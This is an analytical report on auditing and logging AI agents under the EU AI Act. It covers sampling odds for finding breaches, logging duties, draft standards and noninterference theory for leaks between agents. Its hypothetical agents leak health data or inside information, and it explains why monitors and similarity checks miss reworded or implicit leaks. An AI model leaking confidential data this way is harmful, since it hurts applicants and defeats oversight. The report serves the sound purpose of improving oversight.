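The software firm or the employer can also have a reviewer read the records of actual runs. If the record of a run is good enough, the reviewer can determine whether a breach occurred in it. When a rejected applicant complains about Friday's run, the reviewer can go straight to that record. To look for breaches nobody has complained about, the reviewer can sample other runs.

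Suppose the agent makes 100,000 runs in a quarter across all the firm's customers, and health information reaches the second agent in 20 of them. A reviewer reads 500 runs chosen at random. Each breach has a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample contains none of the 20 is about 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%, which leaves the reviewer a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one.

To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 14,000 runs. At fifteen minutes each, 500 runs take 125 hours and 14,000 take 3,500 hours, roughly a quarter's work for eight people. Reading 500 runs is feasible, but finding no breaches in them is weak evidence. By the same 95% standard as for the tests before sale, that result is compatible with nearly 600 breaches in the quarter.

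These odds also hold only if the reviewer, unlike the tester before sale, recognises every breach in the sample. The table shows how the odds change if the reviewer misses some.

| Share of breaches the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 500 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5% | About 14,000 |
| Half | 4.9% | About 28,000 |
| One in five | 2.0% | About 70,000 |
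| One in ten | 1.0% | Out of reach; reading all 100,000 gives 88% |

If the log leaves out the text of the summaries, the reviewer cannot recognise this kind of breach, and a larger sample will not help. Much of what a review can establish therefore depends on what the law requires the log to contain.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will raise about five false alarms in a sample of 500 runs, but only about one such sample in ten contains a real breach. Somebody has to investigate each flagged run more closely before it can support a finding against the employer.

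### Choosing which runs to review

A reviewer is much more likely to find a breach by sampling only the runs in which one could have happened. If the agent keeps no memory between runs, health information cannot leak from the personnel database in a run that never opened it. If the agent opened the database in 5,000 of the 100,000 runs, all 20 breaches must be among those 5,000. A random sample of 500 of them has an 88% chance of including at least one breach, and a sample of about 700 has a 95% chance.

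This works whenever the selected group contains a larger share of the breaches than of the runs. If only five of the 20 breaches involved the database, a sample of 500 runs from the database group would still include at least one breach 41% of the time. But the reviewer would have no chance of seeing the other 15, which might have happened because an applicant mentioned an illness in a CV or because the two agents shared a folder nobody had thought of. It is therefore sensible to keep part of the sample random. If the reviewer takes 400 runs from the database group and 100 at random from the rest, the chance of including at least one of 20 database breaches falls only to 81%, and the reviewer may find a route nobody expected.

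Software can also score the risk of everything the agent does and refer the highest-scoring actions to a person. Sirkkavaara (2026) argues for this in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum. He compares it to the way banks score every transaction as it happens and have staff examine a small fraction. He also wants each score to come with a measure of its uncertainty. A risk of 0.4 that could lie between 0.15 and 0.85 calls for more caution than one that could lie between 0.35 and 0.45.

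Sirkkavaara promotes his own open-source tool for this purpose and gives no figures on how many breaches it catches. Scoring also depends on past cases in which somebody established whether a breach occurred. If reviewers overlooked "often unavailable" in those cases, the software will probably give similar phrases a low score. The software also has to score sequences of actions, because in Sirkkavaara's example, reading, exporting and deleting data look like theft only in combination.

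In a reply on the forum, Remy Wehrung objects that nobody supervises a bank by watching every keystroke. Supervisors rely on clear responsibilities and on being able to audit critical actions, and he would first ask why one agent has permission to read, export and delete the same data. That is a good question to ask about the recruitment agent, and the gateway rule that blocks messages to the second agent after a database query would remove the need to search for this kind of leak. But if the agent needs permission both to query the database and to message the second agent for its work, the employer still has to find out how it used those permissions.

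There seems to be no settled practice for what to show an assessor. Sirkkavaara asks whether notified bodies want to see records of each action, each session or only daily totals, and calls this the biggest uncertainty he hears about from companies that use agents. Totals would not help an assessor find the 20 breaches, because knowing that 99.98% of runs complied does not show which runs did not.

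### Monitoring after sale

The AI Act requires monitoring between audits as well as audits on particular dates. Under Article 72 of the 2024 text, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider follows a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

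If audits take place only in January, a fault that appears in February would go undiscovered for eleven months. Continuous monitoring can shorten that time, and it lets the provider combine data from many customers. A single employer who sees five breaches instead of the expected two cannot tell whether the agent has become worse or the extra breaches are due to chance. Now suppose fifty such employers, with 2,000 runs each, report a total of 250 breaches instead of the expected 100. If the breaches were independent, an unchanged rate would almost never produce that many, so the provider could conclude that either the agent or the way employers used it had changed.

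This monitoring is the best available answer to gradual drift, but it depends on what employers notice and pass on. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider of certain risks and incidents. If recruiters never see the summaries that the first agent sends to the second, the number of reported leaks will stay at zero. The provider also does the monitoring itself, and an independent auditor may later find that it counted the wrong things.

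A monitoring figure, like a test rate, describes many runs. The Act gets closer to a single run after a serious incident, which Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authorities and investigate. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of health information that influenced a rejection might qualify. The investigation would have to reconstruct the run, but it begins only after somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a leak that nobody recognises would not be investigated.

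### Can a periodic audit keep up with an agent?

Janssen draws on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, to give a general argument that a periodic audit alone cannot control an agent. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable states. He used "regulator" for anything that acts to keep a quantity within limits despite disturbances. According to the law, a regulator can succeed only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it must handle.

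In the simplest case, twelve disturbances can occur and the regulator has three responses. If no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12 ÷ 3 = 4. It would need twelve responses to hold the outcome constant.

Janssen applies this to oversight. An agent chooses a new path in every run, while an audit happens only once, so an audit is the wrong kind of regulator for such a system if it is the only means of oversight. He adds that a legal condition can be kept within limits only if somebody can measure it, a channel reports it, a rule determines the response and an intervention carries out that response. If an annual audit in January reveals a leak from the previous June, it could satisfy all of these conditions and still come too late for the applicant.

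The conclusion is sensible, but Ashby's law adds little to it. Janssen calls the argument an application, not a proof, and grades it as a contestable inference in a list of his claims. Nobody has counted how many responses an audit has or how many disturbances an agent produces. The number of paths would be a poor substitute, because the condition in Ashby's simple case fails when one response deals with many disturbances. For example, a gateway that refuses every request to contact an outside service produces the same outcome for a hundred million possible sequences.

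If a reviewer finds one leak and the firm then changes the gateway, the correction applies to every later run, including those on paths the reviewer never saw. An auditor who returns every quarter will probably find a persistent fault eventually, but it can take years. With 20 breaches every quarter and a new random sample of 500 each time, the chance of seeing at least one breach rises from 9.5% in a quarter to 33% in a year and 70% in three years.

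The prospect of an audit can also prevent faults, because it gives a firm a reason to limit the agent's permissions and keep better records. It influences the managers who decide how to build and use the agent, so its effect depends on how far their decisions shape what the agent can do and on whether they believe an audit will happen.

None of this helps to establish what happened on Friday. Ashby's law is about keeping future events within limits, and a reviewer who reconstructs a past run is not trying to control it. Janssen also draws on a related theorem, from which he excludes purely retrospective evaluators. His argument from variety therefore gives an employer a good reason not to rely on annual audits alone, but it does not show that an auditor with adequate records could not make a finding about a particular run.

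### How New York's audit law has worked

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

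For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases, but employers with worse results may have withheld their audits or stopped using the tool.

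Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The result of a review can therefore depend heavily on the reviewer, even when the task is largely to check whether a document is on a website, which is considerably easier than recognising a leak in an agent's summaries.

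These results apply only partly to agents. Neither investigation examined agents, and both looked at whether audits took place and whether employers published them, not at how accurate the audits were. The Illinois law leaves companies less room to exempt themselves, because it determines which companies are covered by their revenue and computing power and requires them to send their audit reports to the authorities. Compliance could be better as a result, though nobody will know before 2028.

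The New York auditors also had an easier question to answer. An employer can calculate an impact ratio from just the numbers of applicants and selections in each group, without recording how the tool reached its decisions. To find out whether the sick-leave note influenced the ranking, an auditor would need the contents of the messages between the two agents.

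## What must an agent's log record by law, and which findings can it support?

An auditor can read what the first agent sent the second only if the software stored it. The AI Act will require the recruitment agent to keep a log, but it lets the software firm decide most of what goes in it. The firm might record when the agent contacted the diploma service but not what it sent. An auditor could not tell from that log whether personal data left the company, and it is not clear that such a log would break the law.

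### The logging duties

The text of the main duty, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is short. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification
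- helping the provider monitor the system after sale, under Article 72
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use, under Article 26(5)

These purposes concern how the system works in general, not what happened to one applicant, although events recorded for the first purpose may help establish that. The Act also requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which leaves room to argue about how much detail the logs need.

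It prescribes minimum contents for a single use, remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Under Article 12(3), the log of such a system must show at least:

- when each period of use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the people involved in verifying the result

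With this log, an investigator can find out which image produced a match, which database the system searched and who checked the result. But the list of required entries doesn't include how long the checkers looked at the match. It also covers only input that led to a match, so someone whose face matched nothing may be unable to prove that the system scanned them.

The Act has no such list for a recruitment agent. It does not require the software firm to record the summaries in step 6 of Friday's run, the data fields in step 5 or the name of the recruiter at the screen.

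The Act is more specific about how long logs must be kept. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer. The software firm or the employer will hold most of the log, depending on whose servers the agent runs on. Neither has to keep records that only the diploma service or the language model's provider controls.

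Six months can be too short a time to keep a log. If the recruitment run took place on 3 March 2028, the firm and the employer could delete its log in early September, provided six months was an appropriate period. An applicant who first heard of the leak in October could find that the log no longer existed.

Article 21 requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs they control when it makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Article 21 does not give a rejected applicant access to the logs, and an authority that uses it will receive only what the firm chose to record.

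### What the draft standards add

Two technical standards are supposed to make Article 12 more concrete: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one adapts it to the AI Act and can create the presumption of conformity.

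Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone to the national standards bodies for comment. DIN, the German standards body, now dates the international text to 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but this does not confirm publication. The catalogue entry for the European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. Publication then would leave providers of recruitment systems about six months before the logging duty applies to them.

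The standards bodies sell the full drafts but publish parts of them for free. The draft *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025) says only that a log entry *can* include a timestamp, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, its severity and a "payload", meaning the data itself. For step 5, the payload would be the names, dates of birth and diplomas. The draft requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, but only "if necessary to manage risk", relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

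The provider chooses which events to log based on risk. The ISO/IEC draft would have the provider justify its criteria, and any limits it sets to protect privacy, in the technical documentation. An authority could then challenge the provider's choice. But according to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the first leak may already have happened by then.

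VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the international draft requires each log to contain. Most of it concerns faults, such as error codes, their severity, failed operations, repeated attempts and recovery steps. The rest is context, such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The fault information would help explain a breakdown, but nothing broke down in step 5 or step 6 of the recruitment run, since every request succeeded. The draft's table of contents also lists "user information transmission" as an event that triggers logging. That might cover the request to the diploma service, although an applicant is not a user of the agent in the ordinary sense.

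For the purposes of Article 12, CEN's European draft defines traceability as the ability of an authority or the provider to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The logs must provide enough detail to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The recruitment agent could pass both tests and still leak the sick-leave note, because the version the firm sold could leak it while doing its intended job.

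The same draft is stricter than the Act on retention. If an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The provider itself assesses whether the harm is irreversible. If an applicant lost a job because of a leaked note, the provider may consider the rejection reversible because the employer can reopen the vacancy, though the applicant might well disagree.

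### What FINRA asks of American brokers

In the United States, FINRA has written specifically about records of agents. FINRA is a non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, includes a section on AI agents, *GenAI*. There, FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step tasks can make an agent's outcomes difficult to trace or explain, which complicates audits. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions and how to monitor its access to systems and its handling of data.

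For generative AI in general, FINRA also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. If one agent had read confidential deal documents and another had written to the trading desk, a supervisor who had these records, and not just a list of actions, could compare the text that went into each model with the text that came out.

FINRA does not require any of this. It says that firms "may wish to consider" these points and that its existing rules, including those on record-keeping, apply to AI as they do to any other technology. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post on agents by FINRA executive Ruppert, includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. American brokers therefore have better advice on what to store than European providers have had so far, but this report gives them no mandatory list for agents either.

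### When a record answers a question

Janssen works backward from the finding an authority needs and asks what a record must contain for anyone to reach that finding.

In his mathematical definition, a record *E* answers a determination *D* if there is a decision procedure *f* such that *f*(*E*) gives the correct yes or no in every case *D* covers. The procedure could be a computer program or a set of instructions for an inspector. If no such procedure exists, the truth of *D* is not a function of the content of *E*, and the record does not answer *D*.

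A record cannot support a finding if two runs that differ on that finding would leave the same record. Suppose runs *a* and *b* would leave the same record, *E*(*a*) = *E*(*b*), but protected data left the company only in run *a*, so *D*(*a*) ≠ *D*(*b*). Any procedure that uses only the record, however sophisticated, gives the same answer for both runs because its input is the same, so it must be wrong about one of them.

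The determinations Janssen has in mind all ask whether an event of a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. He concludes that a record can answer one of them only if it contains two features, in explicit or functionally equivalent form:

- Legal typing assigns the recorded events, data or channels to the legal category in question. A label might classify a date of birth as personal data or a web service as external.
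- The relation links the events in the way on which the answer depends. For example, the record might show that a summary was derived from a certain file, or that an authorisation was valid at 11.58.

He argues that neither feature can replace the other. A record without legal typing may show that something crossed a boundary, but not that it was protected data. A record without the relation may correctly label one agent's reading of a confidential file and another's message to a trader, but not show whether the message drew on the file.

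### One log entry in three versions

A bare log records only which action occurred, when, and whether it was permitted. The table compares a bare log entry for the request to the diploma service in step 5 with two fuller entries. The numbers stand for files and services and have no meaning to an outsider.

| Version | Log entry | Did protected data leave the controlled environment? |
|---|---|---|
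| Bare | 11.31, first agent, request to service 14, permitted | Cannot tell |
| With provenance | The same, plus: content derived from files 201–240 | Still cannot tell |
| With provenance and legal typing | The same, plus: files 201–240 are CVs; content sent is personal data; service 14 is outside the boundary | Yes, if the entry is accurate |

An inspector with only the bare entry cannot tell whether the agent sent service 14 the details of forty applicants, as it did, or only asked which countries the service covered, in which case no personal data would have left the employer. The inspector also cannot tell whether service 14 was external or a program on the employer's own server.

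Provenance, the record of what the information was derived from, narrows down what the information could be but does not establish what it was. An inspector who learned that files 201–240 were CVs would still not know what the agent took from them. It might have extracted a list of universities, without people's names, to ask whether the service could verify their diplomas. That list would be derived from personal data but would not itself identify anyone.

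The third entry is enough to answer the question because a person or software has classified both the content and the destination. Both classifications involve legal judgment. Whether a code number counts as personal data, for instance, can depend on who can link it to a person. The employer also has to decide where its controlled environment ends, and a contractor that processes its data could be inside or outside it. Even then, the entry shows only that personal data left, and not that sending it was unlawful, since the employer may have had a valid reason to check diplomas.

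The example also exposes a weakness in Janssen's criterion that a record always needs both legal typing and a relation. Without its reference to files 201–240, the third entry would still show that personal data went to an outside service. Janssen himself says that a bare log needs only two additions for this determination, the category of the data and the type of channel or boundary, and both are legal typing. His plan for an experiment also refers to determinations that depend on typing but not on a relation. He could reply that "this data was in this message" is a relation too, but then almost any useful log entry contains one. It would be more accurate to say that a record needs whichever of the two the question depends on, and that some of the four questions depend on both.

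One accurate entry can prove that personal data left, but proving that none did is harder. For that, the inspector needs an entry for every message that went out during the run, a correct classification of each, and good reason to believe there was no unrecorded channel. An employer with a perfect record of its diploma requests could still have sent the same data to a monitoring service without logging it.

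### Why an adequate record can still mislead

Janssen calls his two features necessary but not sufficient. A record with both is readable, but it may still be incomplete, selective or mislabelled. A firm could deliberately mislabel the diploma service as internal. It could also do so by mistake, if its settings list every approved supplier as "trusted" and the software treats "trusted" as inside the boundary.

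Software will usually have to apply the labels, because no person can classify every message of an agent that runs thousands of times. Suppose it labels 1,000 outgoing messages, 100 of which contain personal data. It recognises 95 of these and wrongly labels 18 of the other 900. Of the 113 messages labelled as personal data, 18 (about 16%) contain none, and five messages that do contain it have no label. These would be respectable results for a classifier, but an authority should still check the content of the message, if anyone still has it, rather than treat the label as the finding.

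The record also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. A correct entry at 11.31 does not help the applicants if nobody reads it until the following year, or if the person who reads it does not understand it.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Companies often advertise logs in which nobody can change an entry unnoticed. A common way to build one is to link the entries with a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of any text. It is practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint of each new entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

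*h*₅ = *H*(*h*₄, *e*₅)

Here *e*₅ is the fifth entry, *h*₄ is the fingerprint after the fourth and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes *e*₅, its fingerprint no longer matches *h*₅, and correcting *h*₅ would create a mismatch with *h*₆. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint from that point on. To guard against this, the firm can regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider, who would notice if the log no longer matched it.

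This is valuable after a complaint, when the employer has a motive to alter the record. But it protects only what was written. If the fifth entry is the bare one from the table, the chain proves that it still reads "11.31, first agent, request to service 14, permitted", but not what the request contained, because the software never recorded that. Janssen describes this as the difference between integrity and answerability. A typed entry in an ordinary spreadsheet would answer the question, but anyone with access could have edited it.

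Some logs store a fingerprint of the message instead of the message itself, which protects privacy. If the employer has kept the message elsewhere, an inspector can check that it is the one the agent sent, but nobody can recover a deleted message from its fingerprint.

A chain also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose signed records that also cover whether each action was authorised, but even their formal guarantees assume that every effect within a declared boundary has an entry. They say this depends on how a company sets up its system and that cryptography cannot guarantee it.

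Janssen predicts that logging more without adding types and relations will bring diminishing returns for the questions still unanswered. This is plausible for bare entries, since a million lines like the one at 11.31 would show how often the agent contacted service 14 but not what it sent.

### Does a bare log satisfy the AI Act?

Janssen thinks that a bare log may satisfy at least part of Article 12, because the article does not, on its face, require legal types or relations. He relies instead on Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. If nobody can tell from the log whether protected data left, the log cannot be evidence that a person could have overseen that aspect of the run. An employer whose log is lawful could therefore still lack proof of lawful oversight. He grades this reading as contestable.

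Article 12 itself can arguably be read more strictly. The log must record events relevant for identifying risks to fundamental rights, and leaking health information is an obvious risk of an agent that can read personnel files. If every leak looks like an ordinary permitted request, the log would not help anyone identify that risk. On this reading, the recruitment firm would have to record something about the content of what its agents send, even though the article never mentions content.

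A firm could answer that the Act lists what logs must contain for biometric identification, and that the legislator would have done the same for recruitment if it had wanted to. The stricter reading seems better, because Article 12(2) would achieve little for such an agent if a list of permitted actions were enough. But that reading leaves open how much content a log needs, and no court can apply the duty to a recruitment agent before December 2027. If the European standard is finalised with its current definition of traceability, firms could also reasonably argue that they need to show only the right version and the intended purpose.

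### How far the criterion holds

Janssen demonstrates that both features are necessary by showing that a bare log cannot support any of the four determinations. This follows almost immediately from his definition of a bare log as one that contains no legal types, provenance, authority or period of validity. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the logs companies keep are bare.

He lists this objection himself and accepts that the criterion may be trivial if logs in use already contain what it requires. The report includes no survey of real logs. There is some reason to think many contain more than the minimum, because the software has to assemble the full text for every model call anyway and can store a copy, which developers often do to find faults. If the recruitment firm stores those texts, its log contains the forty summaries and the request to the diploma service word for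 word.

In that case nobody needs to have applied a legal label on the Friday. An inspector can open the request a month later, see names and dates of birth, and conclude that they are personal data. The inspector can reach this finding without a label, so the criterion is false unless a stored message counts as a "functionally equivalent form" of one. If it does count, the criterion requires only that the record contain the information the answer depends on.

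The more modest version is still useful because it lets a firm choose between storing content and storing labels. Labels take up little space and are easy to search, so a reviewer could find every run in which personal data went to an outside service. But they reflect how the law was understood when the software applied them. If a court later decides that a certain kind of data is personal, nobody can correct the old labels without the messages.

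Stored messages can be reclassified, but keeping them creates a privacy risk. The log of Friday's run would contain a second copy of forty people's details, including the note about sick leave, for at least six months. Data protection law limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long, and the ISO/IEC draft allows providers to limit the contents of logs for this reason. For an agent that rejects people, it is probably best to label everything and keep the messages for a limited time, encrypted and accessible only for investigations.

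An authority can also use evidence from outside the log. The contract with the diploma service may require every request to include a name and a date of birth. The service may have its own record of what it received and an invoice for forty checks. Together with the bare entry at 11.31, these documents would persuade most judges that the employer sent personal data to another company. An engineer could also testify about how the agent normally builds its requests.

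Janssen could count all of this as part of the record *E*, and his definition would still apply. But it would then cover the whole file of evidence and would no longer show that the log alone must contain everything. He also requires a procedure that gives the correct answer in every case, whereas civil courts often decide on what is sufficiently probable. A record can therefore support a judgment even if one far-fetched alternative makes it fail his test.

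Other evidence takes time to collect, so it helps with one disputed run but not with a search through 100,000 runs. It also worked well here because the data went to another company, which keeps its own records and sends invoices. There is no invoice to check when one of the employer's agents sends a summary to another.

Solozobov (2026) raises the same basic concern in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, which uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that evidence is sufficient for an audit because there is a place to store it. His method grades the evidence separately for each property of a decision and has a category for conflicting evidence, which is better than a plain yes or no. If the gateway's log showed a request at 11.31 and the diploma service had no record of one, the employer could read both records and still not have a clear answer. *Responsible generation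 and evaluation of agentic AI*, a conference paper listed by the University of Portsmouth, also starts from an evaluator who was not present during the run and needs a record of the agent's actions and sources, the controls in force at the time, and any part that human judgment played.

### An experiment that nobody has run

Janssen proposes to test his criterion on people who work in data protection, auditing, AI assurance and related fields. Three separate panels would receive the same cases and the same four questions, but different records:

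| Panel | Record |
|---|---|
| A | Events, times and whether each action was permitted |
| B | The same, plus a diagram of what was derived from what |
| C | Events with both legal types and relations |

Participants would answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". Two people would independently establish the correct answers beforehand, and somebody would settle their disagreements. The main measure would be the share of questions each panel answers correctly. Other measures would be how long participants take, how confident they are and how much the members of a panel agree.

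On questions that depend on a relation, panel C should do best and panel A should answer almost none. If A did as well as C, the criterion would be false or trivial in this setting. If B matched C on questions that depend on legal typing, that would count against the claim that typing is indispensable.

Janssen had not yet recruited participants or decided how many he needed when the report was published in July 2026, and no results appear to have followed. The criterion therefore rests on an argument in a technical report by a single author. He also has a professional interest in the subject, because his consultancy, Apparens, provides AI governance services. Apparens discloses that interest in connection with a related set of concepts for supervisory records, which also have not been independently validated. These are reasons not to treat the criterion as an established standard, but they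 don't make the argument wrong, and a reader can check its logic without trusting the author.

The experiment would also not answer the main objections. Panel C would receive records that already stated that the data was personal and the recipient external, so its members would have little left to work out. If Panel C did best, that would show that practitioners can use such a record, but not that they need one.

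The choice of cases could also distort the scores. The cases come from a sample of European enforcement cases on automated decisions, and if authorities mostly pursued those in which something had gone wrong, one answer might be correct far more often than the other. If "yes" were correct 80% of the time, a participant who always answered "yes" would score 80%. The option to answer "cannot determine" reduces this problem, but participants can still guess.

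These cases also suggest that authorities can use ordinary evidence to reach some findings about automated decisions. To test this, a fourth panel could receive the bare log together with the stored messages, the contract and the invoice. If it did as well as panel C at determining whether protected data left the company, employers could keep those documents instead of labelling every event by type as it happens.

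## Can anyone show that confidential information did not pass between agents?

A bank can store everything its agents read and write and still be unable to tell whether what one agent read influenced another's message. In Janssen's example of an information barrier, agent A is allowed to read a deal room, a restricted set of documents with inside information about a pending transaction, and agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Since both actions are permitted, a breach can occur only if information passes from A to B.

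In a hypothetical version of the case, a bank is advising on a secret bid for a listed pump manufacturer. At 9.05 on a Tuesday, agent A reads the bid. At 9.20 it writes an overview of the industrial sector to a folder that agent B can open. B reads the overview together with the morning's prices and news, and at 9.40 it messages the traders, "Pump makers look cheap, consider buying". The bank has kept all of both models' text inputs and outputs. Nothing the agents wrote after 9.05 mentions the bid, but A may have described pump makers more favourably because it had read the bid.

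*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways confidential information could pass between agents. In explicit propagation, content from a source appears in a later action, possibly reworded. In implicit influence, the source affects what the agent does without appearing in the result. A supervisor would have to consider both, because a trader can profit from a recommendation without knowing the reason for it.

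### Why one run is not enough

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a program can enforce by observing the steps of a single run and stopping the run before it breaks a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that each run satisfies or breaks on its own, and a violation must show up after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone. "Send no message after reading a file" is one such rule. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the agent has read a file.

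A single run can't show whether a rule against information flow was followed. Schneider points out that whether information flows from *x* to *y* in one run depends partly on the values *y* takes in other possible runs. For example, Tuesday's message depended on the bid only if the agents might have sent a different message without it.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of such rules. They call the record of one run a trace. A trace property is the set of traces that a rule allows. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it allows or forbids a system based on all its possible runs together. One of their examples is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs. A single slow run need not break that limit, because the others may be fast.

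Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is a hyperproperty too. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without access can observe. To apply it to the bank, treat the two agents as one system. The documents in the deal room are its high inputs. Its low events are the prices and news that come in and the messages that the trading desk receives. For a deterministic system with the set of possible runs *T*, the condition is:

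∀ *t* ∈ *T* ∃ *t*′ ∈ *T*: high(*t*′) = ∅ and low(*t*) = low(*t*′)

This condition requires that for every possible run *t* there is a possible run *t*′ in which the deal room supplied nothing and the trading desk's side looked exactly the same as in *t*.

| Run | Deal room | Prices and news | Message to the trading desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, which took place | The bid | Tuesday's | "Consider buying" |
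| 2, which did not | Empty | Tuesday's | Either "Consider buying" or "No change" |

If run 2 would also have produced "Consider buying", the bid made no difference on Tuesday. If it would have produced "No change", the system breaks the rule. Run 1 is identical in both cases, so we cannot tell which is true from run 1 alone, however detailed its log.

For a deterministic system, one such pair of runs with different messages can refute noninterference. Confirming it would require testing every possible content of the deal room with every possible set of prices and news. Two runs can refute only the deterministic versions of noninterference, although Janssen describes this as true of noninterference in general. The version that Clarkson and Schneider discuss for nondeterministic systems requires that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secrets of one with the low events of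 the other. Observing two runs without the third does not refute this version, because the third may not have happened yet.

This makes the information barrier an awkward example of a determination, because noninterference also depends on events that never occurred. Janssen offers a second formulation, in which the barrier fails if a recorded chain of derivation leads from A's reading to B's message. One run is enough to check for that. But on Tuesday there was such a chain, through the overview, even if the bid didn't change a word of it.

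### When the model's output is random

A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so the bank needs a version of noninterference for random outputs. A rule that only requires the same outputs to be possible whatever the secret is would be too weak. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, which satisfies this rule because both outputs are always possible. If the system chose the secret 98% of the time, and 0 and 1 each 1% of the time, its output would match the secret 99% of the time and still satisfy the rule. A language model can produce almost any text with some tiny probability, so almost any agent would satisfy it too.

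Probabilistic noninterference compares the probabilities instead:

Pr(*s*₁, [*t*]) = Pr(*s*₂, [*t*])

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are any two starting states that look the same to the trading desk, such as one with the bid in the deal room and one without. [*t*] is the set of all runs that look the same to the desk as run *t*. The two probabilities must be equal for every *t*, so the bid must not change the probability of any message, even slightly.

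Suppose the bank somehow knew that B recommends pump makers in 45% of runs with the bid and 30% of runs without it. The system clearly breaks the rule, but nobody could tell whether the bid caused Tuesday's recommendation. Of 100 runs with the bid, 45 contain the recommendation, and at least 15 of those must be due to the bid. The other 30 might have contained it anyway, or the bid might have caused all 45 and prevented the recommendation in 30 other runs. The probability that B would not have made Tuesday's recommendation without the bid is therefore between one third and 100%, and measuring the two rates more precisely would not narrow that range.

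### Why a match proves more than its absence

Some leaks are still easy to prove. Suppose the bank gave the bid a code name of eight random letters, and that name appears in B's message. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such names, so B would almost never produce this one by chance. The inspector can therefore conclude that B's message would have been different without the bid, even without observing such a run. B might still have found the name elsewhere, for instance in a banker's calendar entry, in which case inside information did reach the traders, but not through A.

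If the code name is missing, the inspector learns almost nothing. In one test case from Cai and colleagues, an agent rewrites a confidential patient note in an analyst's language. The memo gives the diagnosis and the treatment but repeats no passage from the original. Software can compare the meaning of two texts instead of their wording, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on leaks from agents, warns that similarity scores fail on short or restructured texts, and a leak can be as short as "Consider buying".

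An agent can also reveal confidential information without stating it. If B dropped the pump manufacturer from a list of shares to sell, there would be no sentence to search for. A request can reveal information too. Kaptein and colleagues describe an advisory agent that reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. If the task were to fetch one pump manufacturer's price history, the trading agent would have a good idea of the target.

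### What the program code can add

A black-box monitor has access only to the runs it has observed. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a monitor can never reach a verdict on a large class of rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that…". It cannot report a violation, because a matching run may still appear, or compliance, because the next run may have no match. The formula for noninterference has the same form. The earlier refutation from two runs worked only because the system was known to be deterministic, which is already knowledge about its inner workings.

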